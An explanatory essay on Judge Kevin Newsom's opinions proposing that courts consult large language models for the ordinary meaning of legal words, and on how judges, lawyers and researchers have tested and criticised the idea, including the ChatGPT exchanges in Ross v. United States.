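# How courts and commentators have responded to Judge Kevin Newsom's opinions on large language models

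## What did Judge Newsom propose in Snell and Deleon?

In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, wrote two opinions suggesting that judges might consult AI chatbots about what an everyday word or phrase in a legal text means. His court, which ranks just below the Supreme Court, hears appeals from the federal trial courts of Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Newsom first made the suggestion on May 28 in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, an insurance dispute about a trampoline, and returned to it on September 5 in *United States v. Deleon*, an appeal over the sentence for an armed robbery.

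Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), systems that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Newsom wanted to use LLMs to help find *ordinary meaning*, which is what a word or phrase in a legal text would convey to ordinary speakers, rather than a technical or specially defined sense. In *Nix v. Hedden*, an 1893 case that Newsom cites, the Supreme Court had to decide whether a tomato was a fruit or a vegetable for tariff purposes. It followed the common language of people who sell and eat tomatoes rather than that of botanists.

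Ordinary meaning matters most to textualists, who hold that judges should apply the meaning of a law's words, not the purposes or intentions of its makers. In *Extraordinary Meaning*, a note in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, Miller lists predictable decisions, stable law and fair notice among textualism's professed aims. Fair notice means that people can find out in advance what the law requires. Newsom is a committed textualist who addressed his proposal to fellow textualists. He reads private documents, such as contracts and insurance policies, the same way.

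Both of Newsom's opinions are concurrences, which are separate opinions by a judge who agrees with the result, and they do not bind later courts. As Judge Rosenbaum noted in *Deleon*, Eleventh Circuit panels must follow the holdings of earlier panels (the rulings that decided those cases), but not anything else in those panels' opinions. Newsom could persuade other judges, but they did not have to follow or respond to him.

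### A trampoline in Alabama

James Snell ran a landscaping business in Fairhope, Alabama. A family hired him to sink their trampoline to ground level. He dug a pit, put in drainage, built retaining walls of concrete block, topped them with a decorative wooden cap and lowered the trampoline in. A few years later, a girl fell off it and struck her face on the wood. Her father sued and later added Snell as a defendant, but Snell's insurer, United Specialty, refused to defend him. The policy covered only injuries arising from "landscaping", which it did not define. A federal trial judge reviewed the parties' dictionary definitions, decided that installing a trampoline was not landscaping in the everyday sense, and ruled for the insurer.

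On appeal, Newsom also started with dictionaries, but they didn't settle the question. Some definitions suggested that the improvement had to be natural, but that would leave out walkways and accent lights, which seemed to him to count. Others focused on how the land looks. That would rule out regrading a yard to keep water away from the foundations, a job Newsom had once done at his own house and had thought of as landscaping. He then looked at photographs of Snell's work and leaned toward the insurer, because nothing in them looked much like landscaping. But he distrusted this gut reaction because he couldn't explain it.

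On what he calls a lark, Newsom had a law clerk ask ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" The answer described changing the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", with paths, fences and water features among the examples. This matched Newsom's own sense of the word, which covered more than plants and appearance. That match made him wary of accepting the answer, so he asked a second question: "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?" ChatGPT's answer was yes, on the ground that a trampoline changes the appearance and function of the space. Newsom also tried both questions on Google's Bard, since replaced by Gemini. Bard's answer on the trampoline was that it depended on how broadly one defined the word, and that there was no right or wrong answer.

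Newsom took the two chatbots' answers together as indicating that Snell's work, from the pit to the wooden cap, "just might be landscaping". That goes slightly further than the answers support. His trampoline question left out the pit, the walls and the cap, which the parties were also arguing about. Bard's general definition did include retaining walls, but its answer about the trampoline itself was more noncommittal than "might be" suggests.

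ChatGPT's "yes" would have helped Snell, but the Eleventh Circuit ruled for the insurer without deciding what "landscaping" means, and Newsom joined that opinion in full. The court relied on Snell's insurance application, which Alabama law treats as part of the policy. On it, Snell had ticked "No" when asked whether he built or erected recreational or playground equipment.

### Benefits, risks and good practice

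Newsom's best argument, by his own account, is that the models learn from how people use words. Their training text comes largely from the internet and ranges from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads. He put the figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo at 400 to 500 billion words. He reasoned that if ordinary meaning depends on how people talk, a machine that predicts how people use words has some bearing on it. He also argued that the models can use context to distinguish the bat in an attic from the bat in a baseball player's hands, and that they are cheap (his own queries cost nothing) and open to anyone, including the citizens who have to live under the law.

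Newsom also argues that using a chatbot can make a judge's research more transparent, though he concedes that outsiders cannot know exactly what text a model has learned from. The judge can print every question and answer, as Newsom did in an appendix and recommends as a best practice, whereas judges who rely on dictionaries have to choose among definitions and rarely explain the choice.

He preferred LLMs to the other methods researchers have proposed for measuring usage. He thought surveying the public was wildly impractical for a court. Corpus linguistics studies how people use words by searching large, documented collections of real text, and critics had said that the compilers have too much discretion over what goes in. Newsom did not think that LLMs necessarily carry the same risk. A footnote of his gives some reason to doubt this, because in it he admits to being unsure what data the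 models use and notes that AI companies refine it before training.

LLMs sometimes "hallucinate," or produce false statements, and Newsom took this danger more seriously than the others. He expected hallucinations to become rarer, and thought them less of a worry when a judge asks for the general meaning of a word than when a lawyer asks for something specific, such as a case to cite. He added that lawyers also mislead courts, and that no careful judge accepts what they say without checking it.

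Another concern was that people in poorer communities may have less access to the internet and so contribute less to the models' training text. Newsom called this a serious issue but not a fatal one, since the models also learn from digitized print and dictionaries have similar gaps. He also ran a small test of regional usage, a related problem. A toboggan is a sled, but chiefly in the South and the Midlands it can also be a stocking cap. ChatGPT's answer covered only the sled, which is not a trivial omission for a court that sits in the South. Newsom concluded that users may have to include the context in their questions.

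Newsom also considered the risk that a lawyer or judge could shop among models or reword a question until the wanted answer appeared, and that a litigant (possibly an AI company) could try to doctor the training text. He replied that people can already shop among dictionaries, and that full disclosure makes shopping harder. He doubted that anyone could slip in enough text to shift a model trained on hundreds of billions of words, and he suggested asking several models as a further guard. Finally, he rejected the idea that his proposal leads to robot judges, insisting that no judge should take a definition from a chatbot, apply it mechanically to the facts and enter judgment.

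His advice on good practice is partly a criticism of what he had just done:

- Ask what a word means, and not whether it covers the facts of the case. A chatbot's best use, like a dictionary's, is to show how people use language. By this standard the trampoline question, the one with the striking answer, was the wrong one to ask.
- Try several prompts (the questions typed into the chatbot) on several models, and report the prompts along with the whole range of results.
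- Find out how firm an answer is, either by asking the model for its level of confidence or by repeating the question and counting how often the answer comes out the same way.
- Mind the date. Words in a legal text keep the meaning they had when it was adopted. Snell's policy dated from 2017, but for a text of 1787 or 1868 a judge would want to limit the query to the language of the period, and Newsom did not know whether engineers could yet offer that.

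Newsom asked fellow textualists to consider whether LLMs might supply "additional datapoints" to use alongside dictionaries, grammatical context and the canons, which are traditional rules of thumb for reading legal texts. He did not propose replacing any of these. His answer to whether LLMs could be useful in reading legal texts was "a pretty firm 'maybe.'"

### Thirty answers about a robbery

Joseph Deleon robbed a convenience store by pointing a handgun at the cashier and taking the money from the register. The robbery lasted about a minute, and nothing in the record indicates that he touched the cashier. The US Sentencing Guidelines, which federal judges consult in setting sentences, added two levels to the seriousness score of a robbery "if any person was physically restrained". The question was whether pointing a gun at someone physically restrains them.

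The Eleventh Circuit panel held that it did, because two of the court's earlier decisions, *Jones* (1994) and *Victor* (2013), required that result. All three judges thought those decisions were wrong. Rosenbaum, in a concurrence that Judge Abudu joined, looked up "physically" and "restrained" separately, combined the definitions and concluded that the restraint must act on the body.

Newsom agreed with Rosenbaum but saw a gap in her method. As far as he knew, no reputable dictionary defines "physically restrained" as a phrase, and combining the definitions of a phrase's words does not always give its meaning. Nobody could work out what "white noise" means from the entries for "white" and "noise". An LLM learns from phrases as people use them, so he thought it might help most where word-by-word definitions fall short. He had not made this argument in *Snell*, and he did not need it for "physically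 restrained", since he accepted that Rosenbaum's method worked well enough there.

ChatGPT defined the phrase in terms of limiting someone's movement by physical force or some kind of device, and Claude's definition was much the same. When Newsom asked Claude again, he got a slightly different answer. This unsettled him because a printed dictionary doesn't change between readings. He worried that the model might have no accurate prediction to give.

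So he ran what he calls a "mini-experiment". On August 9, 2024, he asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'physically restrained'?" He opened a new chat each time because he had realized that when he earlier repeated a question to Claude in the same chat, the first exchange might have influenced the second answer. His appendix includes all thirty answers.

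The thirty answers vary in length, layout and choice of examples, but Newsom found a common core in them, that restraint required tangible force through either bodily contact or some object. None of them includes a threat at gunpoint among its examples, which fits his reading of the Guidelines. However, the answers agree slightly less than he suggests. Four of Claude's ten count blocking a person's path as physical restraint, though blocking need not involve touching anyone or using an object, and the other six do not list it. This made no difference to Deleon, but it could matter to another robber, since the defendants in a First Circuit case that Rosenbaum discusses had blocked a victim's path.

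Newsom gave two reasons for not minding the variation, one of them technical. An LLM works with probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how predictable its output is. At zero, identical questions should get nearly identical answers. Newsom found no authoritative statement of the settings public chatbots use, but he inferred that they run above zero because people want variety when brainstorming or drafting. When a clerk used a more advanced OpenAI tool to set the temperature to zero, the answer was substantively the same as ChatGPT's earlier one.

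His other reason is an analogy. If every speaker of American English were asked what "physically restrained" means, their answers would differ in wording but share a core, which Newsom considers the ordinary meaning. He therefore came to count small variations in the models' answers in their favor, because they made the models look more like real speakers. His experiment could not test this part of the argument, because asking one model ten times measures how consistent that model is, and he had no survey of real people to compare with the answers.

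He ended somewhat more confident in LLMs than he had been in May. He now thought they may well play a "valuable auxiliary role" in finding ordinary meaning, though without scientific certainty and not as a reason to abandon dictionaries or canons. He still voted to affirm Deleon's sentence because precedent required it, regardless of what the phrase meant to ordinary speakers.

The court kept using its old reading. In October 2025 an Eleventh Circuit (2025) panel cited both *Jones* and *Victor* in finding that two robbers, one of whom had held a store employee in a chokehold, had physically restrained their victims. The wording changed the next month, under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2025). The robbery guideline now requires that someone's freedom of movement "was restricted through physical contact or confinement", while pointing a gun at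 a particular victim counts under a separate firearms provision. Appeals courts had split over how broadly to read the old wording. The Commission listed *Deleon* among the broad readings and adopted the narrower one, which all three *Deleon* judges had preferred. It said it made the change for consistency in sentencing and did not mention AI.

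## How did the press, lawyers and scholars respond?

Newsom expected many readers to condemn his proposal as heresy, but the first commentators mostly liked it. The day after *Snell*, the law professor Eugene Volokh reprinted the opinion's introduction and conclusion in a Volokh Conspiracy post, *Judge Suggests Courts Should Consider Using "AI-Powered Large Language Models"*. He called the opinion "quite detailed and thoughtful" but didn't say whether he agreed with it. Techdirt, a technology blog, ran a long, friendly review in June 2024. Its reviewer, who already used LLMs as a sounding board for articles, thought Newsom had found "a reasonable middle path" between people who hate the idea and people who want AI in everything. The reviewer approved on the condition that judges use the models to think a problem through and never as the final arbiter.

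After *Deleon*, Calvert (2024) wrote *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings* for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The piece placed Newsom "at the leading edge" of judges experimenting with the technology. It relayed his explanation of why the models' answers varied and did not question it.

The sharpest early criticism came from Britain, four days after *Snell*. Granet (2024), in *Using AI for 'plain meaning' is foolish*, praised Newsom's humility but thought him "gravely mistaken". Granet thought Newsom's first impression of the photographs had already solved the problem, because judges are supposed to draw on experience and common sense, even when they cannot fully explain their reasons. Judges have also learned English from speech, which a model's training text largely leaves out. Granet compared a chatbot's output to "the worst sort of hearsay", since the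 same question may get a different answer tomorrow.

This is a fair defense of judicial instinct, but it doesn't help a losing party understand why the judge's instinct went against them. Granet also treats ChatGPT's definition as a weaker version of the reasons Newsom could have given for his first impression, but the definition, if anything, supported the opposite conclusion.

Insurance lawyers had a more practical interest, because coverage often depends on a word that the policy leaves undefined. More than a year after *Snell*, Gross (2025) interviewed several of them for *AI Tools Spark Debate Over Insurance Policy Interpretation*, an article for the legal news service Law360. Matthew Bricker, who represents insurers, expected more judges to admit to using LLMs and thought the models could supplement dictionaries, which lawyers can cherry-pick.

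Two insurance-recovery lawyers, who represent policyholders, were warier. Michael Levine wanted a word in a policy to mean the same thing in five years, but a model's output will change. Tamara Bruno predicted that both sides would hire experts in prompting. She also asked what anyone had gained from Bard's noncommittal answer about the trampoline. ChatGPT's answer in *Snell* would have helped the policyholder, so the lawyers' wariness doesn't simply follow their clients' interests in that case.

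### The scholarly case for asking

Newsom drew on existing scholarship. In "Generative Interpretation" (2024), Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, law professors at Alabama and Pennsylvania, had argued that LLMs could help courts interpret contracts. Their title has become the usual name for asking an LLM what a legal text means. They also argued that the method need not be perfectly accurate if it is harder to misuse than the alternatives.

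In one of their examples, which Scher (2025) recounts in *Beyond Words*, they gave models an entire loan agreement and asked for a score from 0 to 100 on whether it allowed early repayment. Over many runs the models' answer was a clear no, but the court in the real case had found the agreement ambiguous. Consistent answers can therefore differ from a court's reading, though the difference alone doesn't show which was wrong.

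In the Volokh Conspiracy's *Corpus Linguistics v. LLM AIs*, Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert criticize a 2024 study by Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams. By their account, Engel and McAdams took a standard puzzle of legal theory, a rule that bans vehicles from a park, and asked GPT whether various objects count as vehicles. They compared the answers with a survey of people by the law professor Kevin Tobia. After a series of attempts, they found a prompt whose answers correlated highly with the survey for trucks, cars, buses and mopeds, but poorly for wheelchairs, skateboards and toy cars. Lee and Egbert object that the researchers adjusted the prompt until it fitted part of one dataset on one question. If their summary is right, the method also did best on objects such as trucks and cars, for which a judge would have little need of it.

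Later results are more encouraging. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) reports that Johannes Kruse accurately simulated 2,835 people's answers to questions about ordinary meaning by giving AI agents demographic profiles. In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), Arbel repeated three studies of negligence, consent and the reading of contracts, using models in place of human subjects. He concluded that an LLM could work "like a dictionary for reasonableness judgments".

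### Is a chatbot's answer evidence of usage?

Lee, a former justice of the Utah Supreme Court, and Egbert, a linguist, favor corpus linguistics, a method Newsom ranked below LLMs. His best argument for LLMs was the size and range of their training text. Lee and Egbert reply that size doesn't make a collection of text representative. OpenAI discloses only broad categories of sources, so nobody outside the company can check whose English the model has learned.

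Their second point is that even if the training text were a perfect sample of the people whose usage counts, somebody would still have to look at how those people use the word. In *Snell*, that meant finding out whether, and how often, people say "landscaping" about functional work that involves no plants. A corpus search returns passages that anyone can read and count, while ChatGPT's definition is an assertion about usage with no passages attached. Lee and Egbert note in their Volokh Conspiracy post that Newsom credited LLMs with "probabilistically mapping" ordinary usage, yet his *Snell* opinion does not include such a map.

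Brandon Waldon, Nathan Schneider, Ethan Wilcox, Amir Zeldes and Kevin Tobia make a related point in "Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation? Don't Take Their Word for It" (2026). They argue that Newsom assumes a model asked for the meaning of "landscaping" surveys all the uses of the word in its training data. The model may instead be imitating passages in which people explain words, such as those in dictionaries, textbooks and online language forums. If so, a judge who consults a dictionary and then a chatbot may be counting the same evidence twice.

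Waldon and colleagues also started from Newsom's two questions, about "landscaping" and "physically restrained", and made small changes that produced the opposite judgment. They were trying to get that result, and they used only two examples. This is good evidence that an advocate could steer a model's answers, but it doesn't show how often a question asked in good faith gets a wrong answer.

The best reply to Lee and Egbert is that the older tools also have problems. Arbel and Hoffman point to experiments from 2020 in which Tobia, who does not champion chatbots, found that dictionaries, corpus linguistics and ordinary people's intuitions give diverging answers. Some of the critics also grant a reply to the point about imitation. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), which Waldon and Schneider co-wrote, allows that a model able to summarize people's opinions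 about meaning accurately might be a reliable and cheap tool, regardless of where it got them. Researchers can test whether models can do that.

### What the experiments found

Purushothama and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They used 138 short insurance disputes from an earlier study, in which more than 1,300 native English speakers had judged whether a policy covered a loss. Each dispute received about 30 judgments. In one dispute, a sculptor fills an upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". Only 17% of people thought she was covered, while GPT-4 leaned heavily toward coverage.

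The researchers asked 15 models about each dispute, using nine phrasings. Some changes were trivial, such as "no or yes" in place of "yes or no", and others added a negative or asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The models ranged from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama 3 models (2024), and GPT-4 (2023) was the strongest. Most had little training beyond the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers chose those models to test Newsom's premise that a huge quantity of text is enough to teach a model ordinary usage.

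The verdict stayed the same across all nine phrasings in only 9 of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute. Six of the models each gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 disputes when asked the plainest version, which makes them useless for this purpose. GPT-4 was much steadier than the overall figure suggests. It gave the same verdict on at least seven of the nine phrasings for 125 disputes, though on all nine for only five. Some phrasings would also confuse people, such as one that asks whether they disagree that John is not covered. But leaving out the four most troublesome phrasings raised the rate of unanimous verdicts to only a third.

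The researchers then compared the models' answers with the human answers. GPT-4 did best. Its leanings on the plain yes-or-no question accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people favored coverage. After the researchers used the human answers to set the cutoff between yes and no, it matched the majority 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". The researchers consider an error rate of one in six disqualifying.

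Eric Martínez (2025) got nearly the same number but drew the opposite conclusion. He used disputes from decided American cases and found that GPT-4 sided with the majority of laypeople on 78% of them, or 83% where the laypeople had a clear majority. He compared this with how often judges, lawyers and laypeople disagree with one another, and concluded that LLMs can track the public's consensus at least as reliably as courts do. The two studies differ mainly about the standard GPT-4 has to meet. Martínez's comparison is better for Newsom's purpose, because the alternative in a courtroom is a judge consulting dictionaries.

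The insurance experiment used questions about whether a policy covered the facts, the kind of question Newsom advised judges to avoid, so it is weaker evidence about requests for a definition.

In "Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges", Jonathan Choi reworded each of five contract disputes about 2,000 times. Scher reports that GPT-4o (2024) sometimes gave one answer with complete confidence and, after a slight rewording, the opposite answer with equal confidence. Choi also put the same ordinary-meaning questions to eight models and 1,007 people. The models' answers hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.051 on a measure of agreement, compared with 0.285 for the people.

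Arbel and Hoffman reexamined Choi's figures and found more mixed results. By their calculation, rewording changed the verdict of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, at most 3% of the time in two of the five disputes, 2% to 9% of the time in a third, and close to half the time in the other two. They also found that a typical person in Choi's survey differed from the average human answer by 21 to 23 points out of 100, about as much as the models did. That comparison is a good answer to the charge that models are uniquely erratic. But the results are less reassuring for judges, who would want help mainly in hard cases, where GPT-4.1 was least consistent.

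Scher's own experiment used court rulings as the benchmark. He took eight cases that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had decided between January 2023 and January 2025. For each case, he gave GPT-4 Turbo (2023) a hundred paraphrases of the legal question and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. He counted scores near either end as a finding that the text was clear, and averages near the middle as a finding that it was ambiguous. The model differed from the court's majority in four of the eight cases.

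Some of the agreement was also accidental. In a dispute over whether Amazon had to pay workers for time spent in security lines, the scores clustered at 0, 50 and 100. Their average of 66 matched the court's finding of ambiguity only because confident answers on opposite sides offset each other.

The instability in that case is a real finding, but the 50% figure deserves little weight. It comes from only eight cases, and Scher's table shows that the judges split over ambiguity in three of them. Scher also asked in his prompts whether a term applied to certain facts, not whether it was ambiguous. In one, he asked whether a Glock loaded with 17 rounds could accept a "large capacity magazine", and GPT-4 Turbo's score was 100 every time. He counts this as a mismatch because the majority found "large" ambiguous, but the court then accepted a definition of more than 15 rounds, which the Glock meets.

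Stronger models have replaced all of these, and one follow-up suggests that some of the problems are going away. Dawson Petersen, Abhishek Purushothama and Nathan Schneider (2026) collected new human judgments on similar insurance disputes and tested GPT-5, released in 2025, with and without its "reasoning" mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. According to Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to rewording but still did not correlate well with human judgment. More consistent answers help Newsom's proposal because they leave less room for prompt shopping, but they may also be consistently wrong about what people think. None of these tests of ordinary meaning used a model from 2026.

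In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) later found similar results on a related question. They surveyed 500 people and 26 models about 25 quantities that the law requires only to be reasonable, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home. The models' answers broadly tracked the human ones but varied less. They were also more favorable to governments and corporations, and closer to the views of respondents who were white, male, older and more educated.

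Patel and colleagues call for more research to confirm these patterns, which concern reasonableness rather than word meaning. Still, the narrower spread casts some doubt on Newsom's suggestion in *Deleon* that small variations in the answers resemble the variety among real speakers. A tilt toward corporations would also matter in insurance cases, where one side is usually a corporation.

### Objections that better models would not answer

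"Generative Misinterpretation" (2026), by James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein, distinguishes a reliability gap from an epistemic gap. The reliability gap is the inconsistency that the experiments measured, and engineers may close it. The epistemic gap is harder to close because even a perfectly consistent answer might not accurately measure what ordinary people understand. They argue that no experiment can show that a method gets legal meaning right, because there is no "accessible source of ground truth" to check it against.

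Arbel and Hoffman designed their 2026 study as a reply. They took real contracts, hid a clause that the parties had agreed on, described a dispute that the clause would settle, and asked readers to choose among four outcomes. The correct answer was the outcome that the hidden clause provided. Across three contracts, 465 members of the public were right 55% of the time, and 48 lawyers and judges were right 59% of the time. Six models from 2026 averaged 88%, and Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes. The six models averaged 87% on another 119 contracts, most of which were too recent to have been in the training text of at least two of the models.

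Much of this success came from knowing what contracts usually provide. In the first three disputes, the models scored 68% without seeing the contract, and across the 119 their score fell to about 60% when the hidden clause departed from the usual terms. Even so, Arbel and Hoffman have shown that some questions of legal interpretation have answers a researcher can check. Ordinary meaning is a different kind of question because it concerns how the public understands a word, not what two parties agreed. The closest available check is a survey, and Lee and Egbert do not accept surveys as ground truth either.

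Granet goes further and denies that there is any such fact to find. He sees "ordinary meaning" as a legal concept shaped by precedent, much like "reasonable", that only partly overlaps with how people talk. Improving the models could not overcome this objection, which would apply equally to surveys and corpus searches. A textualist can reply that fair notice requires the law's meaning to match the public's understanding of it. Chief Justice John Roberts has at least entertained the empirical view. Purushothama and colleagues quote him suggesting at a Supreme Court argument that the most useful way to settle such questions would be to poll 100 ordinary speakers.

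The changing answers that worry Levine become a bigger problem as models improve, because each new model may produce a different reading of an old policy. Nobody can now check Newsom's results by putting his questions to Bard. Arbel and Hoffman propose that parties name a model in the contract, as they already name the state whose law applies. That would also stop either side from picking a favorable model once a dispute begins. But the proposal doesn't help with statutes or with policies already in force, and it works only while somebody keeps the named model running.

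Commentators have also asked whether consulting a chatbot is fair to the parties. Federal judges may not consider *ex parte* communications, which are contacts about a case without the parties present. Scher argues that consulting a chatbot may be one, because it answers conversationally and gives each user a different response, unlike a web page that everyone can read. Arbel and Hoffman think the answer depends on the question. They consider asking how people use "landscaping" much like opening a dictionary, and would have the judge disclose the tool, the query and the weight given to the result. They compare running the parties' own contract through a model to commissioning an expert report that nobody can cross-examine, so they would require the judge to notify the parties beforehand. Newsom's trampoline question falls somewhere between the two. He published it in full, but only in the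 opinion that ended the appeal, so neither side could respond before the ruling.

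## Have other judges followed him?

Few other judges have followed Newsom, at least in published opinions. The one well-documented later case is *Ross v. United States*, an animal cruelty appeal that the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, the highest court for Washington's local cases, decided on February 20, 2025. In their opinions, Judges Shanker, Howard and Deahl exchanged ChatGPT answers about a dog and a used car, but none of them asked it what a word meant. Two of the three opinions cite *Snell*, and none cites *Deleon*.

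### Cinnamon and the common-knowledge problem

On September 4, 2023, Niya Ross parked on a Washington street, lowered all four windows by three to five inches and left her dog, Cinnamon, in the car for about an hour and twenty minutes. The temperature reached 98°F, a record for the date. A passer-by heard constant barking, couldn't find the owner and called the city, and firefighters got Cinnamon out after she had spent 35 or 40 minutes inside. Aristides Torres, an animal control officer who had answered more than fifty calls about dogs in cars, testified that she "looked fine" but that a longer stay "could definitely have been fatal".

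A trial judge, sitting without a jury, convicted Ross of animal cruelty. The prosecution had to prove that she failed to give Cinnamon proper protection from the weather, and that she knew of a "plain and strong likelihood" of harm. The judge thought anyone could see, without an expert, that a hot car doesn't provide that protection.

Judge Vijay Shanker, joined by Judge John Howard, reversed the conviction for lack of evidence and ordered an acquittal. The prosecution had not proved how hot it was inside the car, or that Cinnamon showed any symptoms of heat distress. It relied instead on common knowledge, meaning facts so widely known that a judge or jury may use them to draw inferences from the evidence. Shanker answered that common sense can help people interpret evidence but cannot replace it. Shade and open windows might have kept the car tolerable, and Cinnamon's good condition made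 that more likely.

His main precedent was *Long v. United States* (2017), which concerned a stolen Dodge Intrepid. The car was ten years old, ran well enough for a police chase and had no serious dents, but the court refused to assume it was worth $1,000 because the prosecution had offered no evidence of its mileage, maintenance or price.

### Deahl's questions

Judge Joshua Deahl dissented. He thought Torres's testimony was enough to support the conviction, and he read the video as showing the car facing the sun with very little shade. He also thought anyone who has opened a car door on a hot day knows how hot it gets inside.

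To check his own common sense, he then asked ChatGPT whether a dog would come to harm in a car for an hour and twenty minutes on a 98-degree day with the windows down a few inches. The answer was an emphatic yes, with a warning that the inside of the car could pass 120°F within minutes and that heatstroke could kill the dog. Deahl had each of his three law clerks ask it the same question. The wording varied a little, but every answer began with "Yes".

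For contrast, Deahl used the facts of *Jordan v. United States*, a 1970 case in which his court had overturned a cruelty conviction. A German shepherd had spent about five hours outside at roughly 25°F. When Deahl asked ChatGPT whether that was harmful, it answered, in effect, that it depended on the dog's health, coat, activity and shelter, and on the length of time, which he had already specified. In legal terms, he took the two answers to mean that the hot car was dangerous beyond a reasonable doubt and the cold yard was not, which matched his own intuition and the result in *Jordan*.

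Deahl wrote that ChatGPT is "definitely not" a good proxy for common knowledge, because it can answer questions that stump most people. When he asked it for the forty-first element in the periodic table, it correctly answered niobium. He argued only that a belief's being true is slight evidence that it is common knowledge, while its being false is strong evidence that it is not. He described the passage as "color commentary" and referred readers who wanted the wider debate to *Snell*, which he called thoughtful and largely agreed with. He would have wanted to discuss the dangers himself if his dissent had carried any force as precedent.

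The reasoning is sound, but Deahl asked an easier question than the one that divided the court. His question left out the shade, Cinnamon's breed and her good condition when Torres saw her. Newsom's trampoline question had the same fault. Deahl also followed only part of Newsom's advice on good practice. He repeated the question, but only on one chatbot, and he didn't name its version. He printed only the opening paragraph of the German shepherd answer and none of his clerks' results.

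### A used car changes the answer

Shanker replied in a footnote with his own ChatGPT query, asking what a clean, working 2002 Intrepid without significant dents or scratches would have been worth in 2012. ChatGPT gave a probable value of $3,000 to $5,000, well above the $1,000 that the court in *Long* had held unproved. Shanker argued that if ChatGPT could answer so confidently about the Intrepid, its confidence about the hot car didn't establish much either.

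Deahl denied any conflict. The answer included the word "likely", which he read as allowing mileage and maintenance to take the price outside the range. That reading is generous, because in the answer, mileage and condition only determined whether a car fell at the upper or lower end of the range.

He then asked whether it was beyond a reasonable doubt that an operable 2002 Intrepid would have been worth more than $1,000 in 2012. He paraphrased the answer as saying that it probably would, but that certainty depended on condition, mileage, location and the market. He asked the hot-car question in the same legal terms and got "Yes, beyond a reasonable doubt".

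Deahl called the new Intrepid question "more targeted", but besides changing the legal standard, he left out that the car was clean and undamaged. His new dog question also left out the open windows. Both omissions helped his side of the argument. He may not have noticed them, and the answers might have been the same with those details restored, but a reader can't tell whether the legal standard or the missing facts changed the answers.

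Two careful judges had each found a wording that supported their own position, much as one would expect from the experiments on rewording. Because they printed their questions, readers can see how this happened, which somewhat supports Newsom's view that disclosure makes prompt shopping harder.

### Howard's warnings

Howard joined Shanker's opinion and wrote separately about AI because these were the first published opinions in which his court had discussed using AI in decisions. He had worked on the subject as part of the D.C. courts' AI task force. He praised Newsom's "insightful concurrence" and raised several points it hadn't covered.

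One concern was bias, which can enter an AI system at several stages. A judge who relies on a biased tool may breach the duty to be impartial. Howard thought ignorance of the technology would be a poor defense, because judges also have a duty of competence.

Howard spent longer on confidentiality. Many AI tools collect what users type and train on it. His court announces which judges will hear a case only a week before the argument, so a judge who uploads the briefs earlier could reveal the assignment to anyone with access to the tool's data. A judge who drafts a decision with such a tool could leak the court's reasoning before its release, and uploading an unredacted record could expose Social Security numbers or children's names. Howard thought tools with strong security could avoid these problems, and was hopeful about products that AI companies had begun to announce for government use.

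Howard saw no such danger in his colleagues' queries, because Deahl's question was too general to reveal the case and Shanker had used the facts of an old case. He also stressed that neither judge had delegated the decision to ChatGPT, and he considered both queries good examples of how a judge might use AI to think more deeply about a problem. He did not discuss whether an appellate judge should look up facts about hot cars at all.

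### From words to facts

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Judge Uses ChatGPT* (2025), Eugene Volokh called Deahl's use of ChatGPT "a step beyond" help with the meaning of a statute. He said he was tentatively "quite skeptical" because he did not think AI systems had proved reliable enough.

Newsom's main argument, that LLMs learn from how people use words, also doesn't apply to a factual question like the risk of heatstroke. A model trained on thousands of warnings to dog owners will probably give the right answer, but only because the warnings are right. Common knowledge is a partial exception, since it depends on what people believe, and their writing is some evidence of that. But Deahl asked ChatGPT whether the danger to dogs in hot cars was real, not what most people know about it.

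The law also treats the two questions differently. The meaning of a word in a statute or an insurance policy is generally a question of law, which judges research for themselves. Whether a dog was in danger is a question of fact, which the judge or jury at trial decides on evidence that both sides can challenge.

Judicial ethics rules protect that division. Part (C) of *Rule 2.9* in the American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct forbids judges to investigate facts independently. They may consider only the evidence and any facts that they may properly "judicially notice", or accept without proof. The District's code is based on the association's model, according to the D.C. Courts' *2012 Code of Judicial Conduct* (2012).

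In 2017 the association's ethics committee applied the rule to the internet. The ABA Journal's *May judges search the internet for facts?* explains that judges may look up legal authorities online, but generally not facts about who did what, when, how and with what intent. The committee made an exception for facts that are generally known and not open to reasonable dispute. Under its test, quoted in McGuireWoods' *ABA-478*, the parties must have a chance to contest information that is "of factual consequence in determining the case". Judges may not do even general reading on a subject to decide a material fact.

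The danger to Cinnamon was the central fact in *Ross*, so Deahl's query looks hard to defend under that test. The exception for generally known facts doesn't help him much. If the danger was beyond reasonable dispute, he didn't need ChatGPT, and if it was open to dispute, ChatGPT's answer couldn't settle it.

Deahl's best defense is that he wasn't finding facts. An appeals court reviewing a conviction asks whether any rational judge or jury could have reached it on the evidence at trial. Deahl would have upheld this conviction on Torres's testimony alone, and he ended the ChatGPT passage with "But I digress".

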